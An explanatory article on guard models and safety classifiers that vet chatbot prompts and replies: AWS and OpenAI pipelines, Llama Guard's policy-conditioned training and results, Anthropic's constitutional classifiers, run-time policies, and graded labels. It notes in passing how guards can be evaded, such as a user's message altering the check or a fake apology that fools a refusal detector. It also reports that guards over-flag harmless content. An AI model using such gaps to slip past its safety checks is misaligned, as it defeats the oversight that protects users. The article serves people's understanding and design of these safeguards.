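# Guard models and safety classifiers as separate judges of what an AI system may say

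## What is a guard model, and what does it judge?

A guard model is an AI system that checks whether the messages between a user and a chatbot are acceptable under a written policy. A separate large language model, the generating model, produces the chatbot's replies. Many guard models are also language models, often smaller ones, that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to output a verdict instead of a conversation. Guard models are a type of safety classifier, which is any system that gives content a safety label or score.

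Developers also train generating models to decline harmful requests themselves, so some of a guard's work is intentionally redundant. One reason for the overlap is that a company can update, calibrate and monitor a guard without changing the generating model, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an openly released guard, points out. The guard also provides a backup when the generating model's training fails.

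Either way, a system other than the one that generates the output judges what is acceptable, and the two can disagree. People also have to write the policy and check that the guard follows it. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of moral decision-making by machines, have long discussed separate moral evaluators that would vet another system's choices. Guard models now do a narrow version of that job in commercial products.

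### One message through a guarded system

Suppose a user asks a shopping site's assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The user wants to avoid an accident, but the question shares some words with one about poisoning. The site runs its assistant on Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives developers access to language models, and has switched on the service's guard. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of events.

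The guard checks the user's question before there is a reply. It applies several filters at once, which may cover harmful content, topics the developer has ruled out, personal data and specific words. If the check finds a violation, the user receives a message the developer prepared in advance, and AWS discards the generating model's run. The developer pays only for the check.

If the question passes, the guard then checks the generating model's answer. It can replace the whole answer with the prepared message, mask sensitive information in it, or let it through unchanged. Blocking an answer costs more than blocking a question, because the developer pays for both checks and for the unused answer. The guard can also be set to report what it finds without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this setting for testing whether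 a guard works as intended.

The guard in this setup cannot ask the user what the question is for, and masking is the only way it can repair a reply that is mostly fine. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a system can also log a flagged prompt, escalate it for review, or route it elsewhere. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses this kind of routing as a fallback. Its *Refusals and fallback* describes how, for some categories of flagged request, a less capable model can answer in place of the one the user asked for.

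Larger developers split the check into stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only some of it to a model that needs more. The first stage checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity, in a way that matters for the safeguards. It might well flag the cleaning question. A flagged message isn't blocked at this stage but goes to a slower model, which reasons about where the reply falls in a detailed taxonomy of threats and blocks only high-risk replies. The design is largely meant to save compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some launches this sort of safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of the company's total compute, even with small classifiers deciding what the reasoning model had to read.

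Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing the text as the model produces it, but the guards that *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls post-hoc safeguards classify a reply only once it is complete. OpenAI warns developers who use its moderation model that the scores for a streamed reply arrive after the full text. The user may have read the reply by then. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that read the generating model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. If the pattern looks dangerous, the stream pauses while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or stops for good. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers can also stop a reply partway through.

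### Prompt, reply and exchange

A prompt check mostly judges what the user wants. The first release of HaloGuard checks only prompts. A prompt check acts before the generating model has produced anything, but intent is hard to infer from wording, since a fraudster and a reporter covering fraud may use the same terms. It also can't show how the generating model would have answered, and many nasty prompts get harmless replies.

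A reply check judges what the generating model wrote. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces another guard model, defines the task as deciding whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. The prompt matters because a reply like "About twice that amount should do it" is fine after a question about rice but alarming after one about sleeping pills. A guard that reads the reply together with the prompt is an exchange classifier. In its survey of existing systems, *ExpGuard* (2026) describes BeaverDam, a 2023 guard that takes both as input.

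Some policies can't be applied to a reply without reading the rest of the exchange. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents a policy written for Meta's guard model of the same name. Under one of its rules, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, a reply that does not provide links to appropriate health resources is unacceptable, even if it is entirely supportive.

For the same paper, Meta's in-house testers labeled 13,997 prompts and the reply to each, judging prompt and reply separately. They marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 replies as unsafe. So at least 678 acceptable prompts received unacceptable replies, which even a perfect prompt check would have let through. Meta generated the replies for this dataset with a deliberate mix of cooperation and refusal, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real traffic.

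A guard that reads the prompt along with the reply can learn to flag any reply to a harmful question, because harmful questions and harmful replies tended to occur together in its training data. Refusals are the most likely to be wrongly flagged this way. *Safety Reconstructed* raises this problem and argues that a guard should judge a reply by its content.

### Refusals and blocks

A refusal is a reply in which the generating model itself declines a request, while a block occurs when the guard stops or replaces a reply. The two can look identical to the user, who sees an apology instead of an answer. But they come from separate systems with different training, so a developer who wants to fix an unwarranted one needs to know which system produced it.

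The industry's vocabulary blurs the difference between a classifier's block and a model's own refusal. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a reply, the company's API (the interface through which other software calls the model) returns the label "refusal". When Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A developer who counts that label therefore counts the classifiers' blocks and misses every refusal by Claude itself. The API also returns a block as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

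Guards check refusals just as they check other replies. OpenAI cautions that its moderation model can flag a refusal that discusses the harmful content being withheld. One remedy is to detect refusals separately. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that also decides whether a reply complies or refuses, and a fixed rule then marks any detected refusal as safe. This works as long as the detector is right. A reply might open with an apology and then supply the harmful instructions anyway, and if the detector mistakes it for a refusal, the rule will mark it safe.

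How much protection a guard adds on top of refusals depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. Suppose the generating model wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests and the guard misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get through both. If the guard misses every request the model wrongly answers, 5% get through, the same as with no guard. To "decorrelate" its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra's own safe responses separately from the classifiers, according to the system card.

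### Scores, thresholds and errors

A guard model's verdict usually starts as a number. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Higher scores mean more confidence that the content belongs in that category. A developer who uses the scores has to pick a threshold above which the application treats content as unacceptable. OpenAI advises treating the results as signals for the application's own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that thresholds may need recalibrating because the company keeps upgrading the model.

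A guard can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false positive is acceptable content that the guard flags, such as the cleaning question. A false negative is unacceptable content that it misses. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 messages, of which human reviewers judged 100 unacceptable and 900 acceptable.

| Threshold | Unacceptable, flagged | Unacceptable, missed (false negatives) | Acceptable, flagged (false positives) | Acceptable, passed | Precision | Recall |
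|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 885 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually unacceptable. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags 125 messages and is right about 80, so precision is 80/125, or 0.64. Recall is the share of unacceptable messages that the guard catches, here 80 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 0.8 gives 30 fewer false positives (acceptable messages that are flagged) but 20 more false negatives (unacceptable messages that are missed). Avoiding this trade-off requires a better classifier, not a different threshold. How many false positives are worth accepting to prevent one false negative depends on what the policy is protecting against and can't be determined from the scores.

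Precision also depends on how rare the bad messages are. One in ten is a high estimate for a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose the rate is one in a thousand, and the guard performs as in the first row, catching 80% of unacceptable messages and wrongly flagging 5% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it catches 80 of the 100 bad ones and flags 4,995 good ones, so more than 98% of its flags are mistakes. This is a good argument for a cascade, because the first classifier can use a low threshold and raise many false alarms if its flags only send messages on for a more careful check.

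### From comment sections to chatbots

The tools that came before guard models moderated what people posted online. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helps publishers and platforms find abusive comments. It gives text a probability for each of several attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat. OpenAI's moderation endpoint worked similarly, with eleven categories in 2023, and now has thirteen, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

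Inan and colleagues call these tools a reasonable starting point for moderating chatbots, but thought them inadequate. None of the tools distinguished the user's role from the assistant's, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. Each tool enforced one fixed policy, and developers could not fine-tune it for their own purposes because it was available only through an API. All of them ran on small models that were less capable than the large language models that had since appeared. Chatbots also write at different lengths and in a different style from people, and the possible harms go well beyond the hate speech that comment moderation mostly deals with.

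The complaint about fixed policies follows from how developers build these classifiers. They label thousands of examples according to a policy and train the classifier on the labels. OpenAI explains that the classifier never receives the policy itself and infers the rules from what the flagged examples have in common. Developers therefore have to retrain the classifier when they change the policy.

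Meta measured the mismatch on its own test prompts, with every threshold set at 0.5. Llama Guard reached a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.864. OpenAI's endpoint had almost the same precision, 0.874, but a recall of only 0.250, and Perspective API had a precision of 0.817 and a recall of 0.219. The older tools were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed three quarters or more of what Meta's labelers considered unsafe. The comparison favors Llama Guard because the test set follows Meta's own taxonomy, on which Llama Guard was trained, and includes categories such as illegal weapons that Perspective API was not designed to cover. Some of the misses are therefore disagreements about policy rather than failures of detection. A threshold of 0.5 also may not suit every tool equally.

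Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective API's last day of service and cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Researchers will miss it more than chatbot developers will. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. OpenAI's moderation model now gives separate results for a chatbot's input and output, but it still applies the same list of categories to both. Llama Guard dealt with the fixed policy more directly, by putting the policy's text into the guard's input next to the conversation.

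## How does Llama Guard turn a written policy into a verdict?

Llama Guard takes its policy and the conversation as one continuous text and generates its verdict as the next word. The original version, which Meta released in December 2023, is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2, Meta's language model at the time. Llama 2 came in three sizes, and Inan and colleagues chose the smallest, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), mainly because it would be cheaper to run.

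### From the policy to the first word

Suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot how to get cigarettes, and the chatbot suggests having an older friend buy them. A developer can check that reply by sending Llama Guard a text with four parts.

| Part of the input | What it contains | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Numbered categories, each with a plain-language description | Six categories, with Regulated or Controlled Substances as number 4 |
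| Role to judge | An instruction to assess either the user or the assistant | The assistant |
| Conversation | One or more turns | The question about cigarettes and the chatbot's suggestion |
| Output format | The form the answer must take | "safe" or "unsafe", then the codes of any violated categories on a new line |

The other five categories in Meta's 2023 policy are Violence & Hate, Sexual Content, Guns & Illegal Weapons, Suicide & Self-Harm, and Criminal Planning. Category 4 covers statements that could help people illegally obtain or use controlled substances such as tobacco, so the chatbot's suggestion breaks the policy.

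The same model judges both prompts and replies, and only the wording of the instruction changes. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a template for later versions of Llama Guard. To get a verdict on the user's message, a developer using this template leaves out the reply. To get a verdict on the reply, the developer keeps the user's message as context, but the guard assesses only the assistant's last message.

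A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the verdict takes one step. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.93 and "safe" 0.07, the guard's score for the reply is 0.93. The model then writes the more likely word, "unsafe", followed on the next line by O4, the code for the fourth category.

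A developer can use the guard's written verdict or apply a threshold to the score, and the two methods sometimes give different results. With a threshold of 0.95, the application would let this reply through even though the written verdict was "unsafe".

Llama Guard writes its verdict before the category code, so a code such as O4 labels the verdict but plays no part in reaching it. The code also has no score of its own. To get a score for each category, a developer has to run the guard once per category, with only that category in the guidelines. Some newer guards avoid this repetition. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes one, PolicyLM, that returns scores for several categories in one pass.

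Because everything goes into one text, the user's words reach the guard through the same channel as the developer's instructions. Inan and colleagues warn that a malicious message might therefore alter or bypass the check.

### Training a guard to read its policy

Inan and colleagues built their dataset from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They discarded the original replies and had one of Meta's models write new ones. Meta's in-house red team, whose usual job is to get models to produce unsafe output, labeled the resulting 13,997 pairs and assigned a category to each prompt and reply. About three quarters of the pairs were used for training, and the rest became the test set.

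The categories are very uneven in size. Criminal Planning accounts for 3,915 of the prompts, Guns & Illegal Weapons for 166, and Suicide & Self-Harm for 89. Llama Guard's score on Suicide & Self-Harm is therefore based on only about two dozen test prompts.

Training on these examples unchanged would have done little to make the model's verdicts depend on the written policy. The guidelines would have listed the same six categories every time, so a model could have done just as well in training by learning what Meta's red team objected to, without using the guidelines.

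Meta changed some of the examples to prevent this. One change deletes a random number of categories that the example does not violate and keeps the label, so the guard learns that the list can vary without changing the right answer.

The more interesting change deletes every category that the example violates and relabels the example "safe". In the cigarette case, deleting Regulated or Controlled Substances from the guidelines changes the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe", even though the conversation is identical. The two versions differ only in their policy, so the model can't get both right without using it. Meta also shuffled the category numbers between examples so the model couldn't memorize what O4 stood for.

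After this training, "safe" means only that the content breaks none of the listed rules. If a developer leaves self-harm out of the guidelines, the guard will probably pass instructions for self-harm, because Meta trained it to do so.

The relabeling can produce debatable labels. Criminal Planning covers help with crimes that no other category covers. Once the category on controlled substances is removed from the guidelines, helping a minor get cigarettes arguably becomes Criminal Planning. A careful reader of the shortened policy might still answer "unsafe", but the training data would label it "safe". Inan and colleagues don't discuss such cases, so it's unclear how common they were.

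Deleting whole categories is also a crude way to teach the model to read its policy. The Llama Guard paper describes no examples that keep a category but change its definition, for instance to allow tobacco and forbid alcohol. The French company Mistral AI trained its 2026 guard, Shieldstral, on finer distinctions. According to *Introducing Shieldstral*, a language model rewrote safe texts so that each one broke a given policy but not a deliberately similar one.

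### The 2023 results

Inan and colleagues mainly report average precision (AUPRC), the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows how precision changes as lowering the threshold catches more of the unacceptable content, so the measure doesn't depend on any one threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of unacceptable items in the test set, which is about 0.48 for Meta's prompts.

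| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard clearly won on Meta's data and narrowly lost to OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's data, so each company's classifier did best on the test that matched its own policy. ToxicChat, a collection of about 10,000 samples from real conversations with chatbots, is a neutral test because none of the three classifiers was trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest there too, but all three did much worse than on the other two tests. These results are from 2023, and other guards have since outperformed the original Llama Guard.

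Meta also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with the policy in its prompt and no special training. GPT-4 gave no probabilities, so Inan and colleagues compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. GPT-4 scored 0.816 on Meta's prompts, against Llama Guard's 0.872. GPT-4 caught more of the unsafe prompts, 95% against 86%, but raised more false alarms. Even in 2023, a capable general model given only the written policy could come close to a trained guard, though it cost more to run than a 7-billion-parameter guard.

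### How well did it follow a new policy?

Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's dataset to test whether a developer could switch policies without retraining the guard. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in its guidelines and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples for each category raised the score to 0.872, just above the 0.856 that OpenAI's tool scored.

Swapping the entire policy produced a gain of only 0.010. The guard may have made little use of the new text and kept applying what it had learned from Meta's labels. Or the new text may have made little difference because both policies prohibit hate, violence and encouragement of self-harm, so most of the dataset gets the same label under either one. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it scores only whether each prompt is labeled unsafe, and that label is usually the same under both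 policies.

Scores fell when Inan and colleagues also required the right category. Llama Guard did not distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, partly because Meta's training had put all three into one category, while OpenAI's policy separates them. Its old taxonomy was evidently still affecting its answers under the new policy.

The better evidence that Llama Guard's verdicts depend on its written policy comes from Meta's own test set. To score each category, Inan and colleagues gave the guard only that category and counted violations of all the others as acceptable. Weapons prompts make up about 2.5% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's data, so a guard that flagged everything harmful, whatever its guidelines, would be wrong about almost every flag in the weapons test. With only the weapons category in its guidelines and a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision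 of 0.611 and a recall of 0.943, which it could not have achieved without using the policy.

So the guard had learned to switch its trained categories on and off. The 0.010 gain doesn't show whether it could also apply a definition it had never seen. A convincing test would use conversations that one policy allows and another prohibits, and check whether the verdict changes with the policy. Later developers have at least built tests around unfamiliar categories. On Mistral's test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the highest score, 94.1%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

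Developers with their own labeled data can fine-tune the guard instead. After training on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as plain Llama 2 trained on all of it. Its earlier training on Meta's taxonomy helped it learn a different one, so it is a useful starting point even for developers who reject Meta's policy.

### Llama Guard 3 and 4

Meta's later versions keep the basic design but change the policy and accept a wider range of inputs. *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes a guard built on Llama 3.1 that covers eight languages. Thirteen of its 14 categories are the hazards on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The other is abuse of code interpreters, which let a chatbot run programs. The category codes now begin with S instead of O, but the score still comes from the first token.

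Llama Guard 3 can also judge a chatbot's use of search and code tools. To reduce false positives, Meta added harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse to the guard's training data. On Meta's internal English test, the share of acceptable replies that the guard flagged fell from 8.1% for Llama Guard 2 to 4.0% for Llama Guard 3. For code tools, it fell from 67% to 12.5%.

A language model cannot always judge some of the new categories from the text alone. Whether a statement is defamatory or gives the wrong voting date depends on facts that may be missing from the guard's training data. Meta recommends more complex systems for applications where these categories matter a lot.

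A separate version of Llama Guard 3 handled images. Llama Guard 4, released on April 29, 2025 according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, handles both text and images in one 12-billion-parameter model and accepts several images at once. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that sends each token through only some parts of its network. Meta kept only the part that every token passes through and fine-tuned it as a guard.

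Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* gives these results for checking replies on an in-house test set:

| Content | Unacceptable replies caught | Acceptable replies flagged | F1 | Change in F1 from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +8 points |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 0 |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +8 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +17 points |

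In the seven other languages, Llama Guard 4 missed more than half of the unacceptable replies. The English row implies an F1 of 0.53 for Llama Guard 3, yet Meta had earlier reported 0.939 for the same model on a different internal English test. The newer test gives every category equal weight, however rare or difficult, which may explain part of the gap. A single score from a developer's own test is weak evidence of how a guard will perform elsewhere. In tests by Alibaba's Qwen team, Llama Guard 4 averaged slightly below Llama Guard 3, the reverse of their order in Meta's results.

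Groq, a company that runs other developers' models as a service, switched off Llama Guard 4 on March 5, 2026, and pointed customers to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, according to Groq's *Model Deprecation*. Groq also dropped Meta's general-purpose Llama 4 models that year, so the decision wasn't only a judgment on the guard. Developers can still run Llama Guard on their own machines because Meta published its weights (the trained parameters).

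Meta no longer uses the Llama name for its new models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model in a new family and Meta's first language model in a year (Williams, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, 2026). An open Muse model followed in August (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Meta's documentation still lists Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model.

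### Other ways to produce a verdict

Other guards turn text into a verdict differently. Shieldstral's method is the closest to Llama Guard's. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and the system uses only the model's raw scores for the tokens "yes" and "no". If those scores are y and n, the safety score is eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ), which lies between 0 and 1.

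A classification head is a small extra layer on top of a language model. It converts the model's internal numbers into a separate probability for each label, without generating text. This is fast, but the developer usually has to choose the labels before training, so it has the same problem with fixed policies as older moderation tools.

Some guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read the developer's policy and reason about how it applies before giving a verdict. They can consider definitions and exceptions one at a time, whereas Llama Guard decides in a single step. This reasoning takes longer and costs more. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because the written reasoning may have made one verdict almost certain before the model gives it.

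None of these approaches alone determines when to stop a reply that is still appearing on the user's screen. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen's guard. The generative version writes its verdict as Llama Guard does, but adds a third option, "controversial", for content that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. The streaming version uses classification heads to judge every token as the generating model produces it.

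Training the streaming version required a label for each token, but people rarely agree on the exact word at which a reply turns harmful, so the Qwen team automated the labeling. It cut each harmful reply off after a given token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate. Because models sometimes continue an innocent opening in a harmful way, a larger model then judged the cut-off text without the continuations. The first token flagged by both checks marked the start of the harmful part, and every token after it received the same label.

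Judging every token creates many chances for a false alarm. When *NExT-Guard* tests streaming guards, it counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one token in a thousand, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-token reply is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Qwen's streaming guard therefore acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. This would almost eliminate false alarms if errors were independent, but real errors probably cluster around the same difficult phrases.

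The streaming version scored about two points lower on average than the generative one, which judges a reply only once it is complete. In about 86% of 813 test replies, its first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the unsafe content. It did worse when the text included the generating model's reasoning, which is long and informal, and detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two thirds of those cases.

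## Who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and in what form?

The rules for what a guard should flag take four main forms: a hazard list shared across the industry, a constitution that the developer turns into training data, a policy that a business supplies each time the guard runs, or a graded scale with a middle band between safe and unsafe. Some guards combine these forms.

### One question under three policies

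Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The chatbot gives the limit printed on the packet, warns that exceeding it can cause serious harm, and says to call a poison center after an overdose. The user could be a careful parent, a nurse or someone considering suicide, and the message doesn't show which.

The table applies three policies to this exchange. The self-harm policy's wording comes from *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small classifier built around a public hazard list. The other two policies are made-up examples.

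| Policy | Wording | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm category | Flag "encouragement of, or instructions for, suicide and self-injury" | Acceptable | The reply warns the user and gives no instructions for self-harm |
| A hospital's own policy | Allow dose limits and overdose information. Flag any dose recommended for a particular patient | Acceptable | The reply concerns the drug in general |
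| Three-tier policy | Safe: general medicine safety. Controversial: dangerous amounts, where the user gives no reason. Unsafe: help with self-harm | Controversial | The user gave no reason |

Small changes in wording reverse these verdicts. If the self-harm category covered any statement that "could help" someone harm themselves, a guard applying it literally would have to flag the packet limit. Meta's 2023 category on controlled substances has similarly loose wording.

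The hospital's policy depends on the words "particular patient". If a nurse adds a patient's weight and the chatbot works out a dose, the guard should flag the reply, although it has nothing to do with self-harm. The three-tier policy doesn't settle what happens to the painkiller reply, because somebody still has to decide whether the application shows controversial content.

### A shared hazard list

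The self-harm category corresponds to item S11 on the AILuminate hazard list, which is set by a working group at the MLCommons consortium. Meta adopted the MLCommons hazards for Llama Guard 3. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the group wants an international standard that companies, academics and regulators can all use, so the list has to be simple and easy to understand.

A list that simple can't cover every setting. The painkiller question also involves S6, specialized advice, which includes medical advice. Whether such advice is acceptable depends heavily on who is asking and where. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies eleven of the twelve hazards, omitting specialized advice, which it calls contextual.

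The same benchmark separates scoring a reply from deciding whether it is a violation. Annotators give each reply one score for how far it legitimizes a hazard and another for how far it enables one, and a separate document defines which scores count as violations. MLCommons can therefore change the cutoff without rewriting the annotators' instructions, and a critic can see whether a disputed verdict comes from the scoring or from the cutoff.

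A public list of hazards from an outside body gives developers a common vocabulary, makes their guards easier to compare, and makes it harder for one company to redefine a harm quietly. But the list exists in several versions. AILuminate 1.0 has 12 hazards, while Llama Guard 3 uses 13 from MLCommons, so two developers can both follow the standard and cover different hazards. A business that deploys a guard also has little say over the definitions.

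*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a published taxonomy of 28 categories as its default, partly to avoid building its developers' own biases into a new one. But operators can widen, narrow or add categories while the guard is in use.

### A constitution that becomes training data

For Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the policy is a pair of plain-language lists, one of forbidden content and one of permitted content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give an example that covers chemical weapons. "Purifying restricted chemicals" is on the forbidden list, and "Explaining high-school chemistry" is on the permitted one. Anthropic turns the lists into labeled examples:

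1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests, writes requests that span the categories.
2. The same kind of model writes harmful and harmless replies to the requests.
3. Another model filters out accidental refusals, which would make the training data worse.
4. Anthropic translates and paraphrases the examples, and disguises some of them in ways that attackers use. The meaning stays the same. Automated red-teaming adds further attacks.
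5. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless material, collected from outside contractors instead of customers' conversations, and trains the classifiers on the whole set.

The permitted list is mainly meant to prevent false positives. Some of its entries share phrases with the forbidden list. For example, "scaling up production" appears on the forbidden list with restricted chemicals and on the permitted list with agriculture, so a classifier can't judge both correctly from the phrase alone.

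The "harmless" list also includes planning an assassination, creating a fake ID and hacking into hospitals. These count as harmless here only because they don't involve chemical weapons, which are all this classifier is meant to detect. Other safeguards have to catch them. The painkiller question would pass too, since the list includes explaining common medications and their uses, but passing doesn't mean it's safe to answer someone who is suicidal.

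Anthropic decides what goes on the lists, though part of the line comes from a treaty, because the forbidden list refers to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sharma and colleagues published both lists for this example but left out some details of the method for security reasons. The prototype that outside testers attacked used a different constitution.

Publishing the lists lets outsiders dispute where Anthropic intends to draw the line, but they can't tell from the lists where the trained classifier draws it, because the classifier learned from generated examples that may represent the lists badly. Changing the line means editing the lists, generating new data and retraining the classifier. That is less work than having people label a new dataset, but a hospital still couldn't do it quickly.

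HaloGuard, from the company Astroware AI, applies this approach to a much wider range of harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a constitution with 29 harmful policies and 17 harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Its developers pair each harmful subcategory with a harmless one that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, they might pair an arson request with a question about how fire investigators detect accelerants, and a request about overdosing on painkillers with a question about how hospitals treat an overdose.

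Of about 1.26 million records in the data, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic (the near misses), and 17% are everyday requests.

The developers at first translated only the harmful examples, so the guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence, although nobody had written a rule against Chinese. The developers now translate both the harmful and the harmless example in each pair into 46 languages.

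Writing thousands of subcategories defines the intended line more precisely and makes errors easier to trace. If the harmless examples for one policy repeatedly contain usable instructions, HaloGuard's developers treat this as evidence that they wrote the policy or the generation prompt badly. The finished guard, however, outputs only a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a broad category, so users don't see the subcategory that would explain a disputed case.

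### A policy supplied when the guard runs

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) argues that businesses need guards that can enforce each business's own rules, such as "Do not give discounts", which appears in its dataset. It cites the case of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot offered by mistake. A standard hazard list would not have helped the airline.

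DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard both read the policy at run time, so a business can change it without retraining the guard. OpenAI lets the developer choose the policy and decide how to respond to a verdict. A gaming forum, for instance, could use the guard to find posts about cheating.

This flexibility makes drafting the policy important. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria for both violating and acceptable content, and short examples near the boundary. It also advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, although the guard can handle much longer ones. Adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

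In the guide's sample policy for teenagers, "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is acceptable, but adding "to try the challenge", a reference to an online dare that involves taking too much of the drug, makes it a violation. The policy also explicitly allows advice to contact poison control after someone takes too much medication, so the chatbot's painkiller reply would probably pass.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) lets the user supply whole documents, such as terms of service or a law. The system retrieves the most relevant passages. One language-model agent then argues that the reply is dangerous or breaks the rules, another defends it, and a third judges the debate.

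CourtGuard's judge gives 1 to 3 points for the regulatory threat and 1 to 3 for the practical threat. A total of 5 or 6 is unsafe, 4 is borderline and anything lower is safe. A reply that plainly breaks a company's rule but could hardly hurt anyone would get 3 + 1 = 4, so the system would call it borderline. The company that wrote the policy doesn't fully control the line, because CourtGuard's designers decided that practical danger should count for half the score.

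Any run-time policy shifts responsibility to whoever writes it. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a guard that follows a policy exactly is only as good as the policy, and that a vague or overly broad one could automate censorship. The business can also change its rules without telling users, who may never learn which rule blocked a reply.

The business itself gets a better record because gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) cautions that this reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. An auditor has to compare the reasoning with the policy, since the reasoning alone doesn't prove that the guard applied the right rule.

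### Labels with a middle grade

A developer can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts its "controversial" label as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. Under the made-up three-tier policy, strict mode would therefore block the painkiller reply and loose mode would allow it, even though the guard would give it the same label in both.

The choice of mode greatly affects the guard's scores. In one group of eleven paired results, the 4-billion-parameter guard's F1 was 13 to 44 points lower in loose mode than in strict mode. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages the guard's better score on each benchmark. This is generous, because a business has to choose a mode before it knows which answers a benchmark would count as correct.

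The Qwen team decides which content counts as controversial, and the deploying business decides whether to treat it as safe or unsafe. This is more flexible than a fixed yes-or-no line, but the business's choice applies to all controversial content at once. A pharmacy that wanted to allow frank discussion of drugs but stay strict on sexual content couldn't do both with this one setting.

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish guard trained on labels from more than 1,500 volunteers, who rated 6,885 texts, with an average of seven or eight ratings per text. The guard predicts the percentage of people who would put a text in each of five categories, including hate and self-harm. If 66% of raters call a text hateful, its training label for hate is 0.66 rather than a simple "yes".

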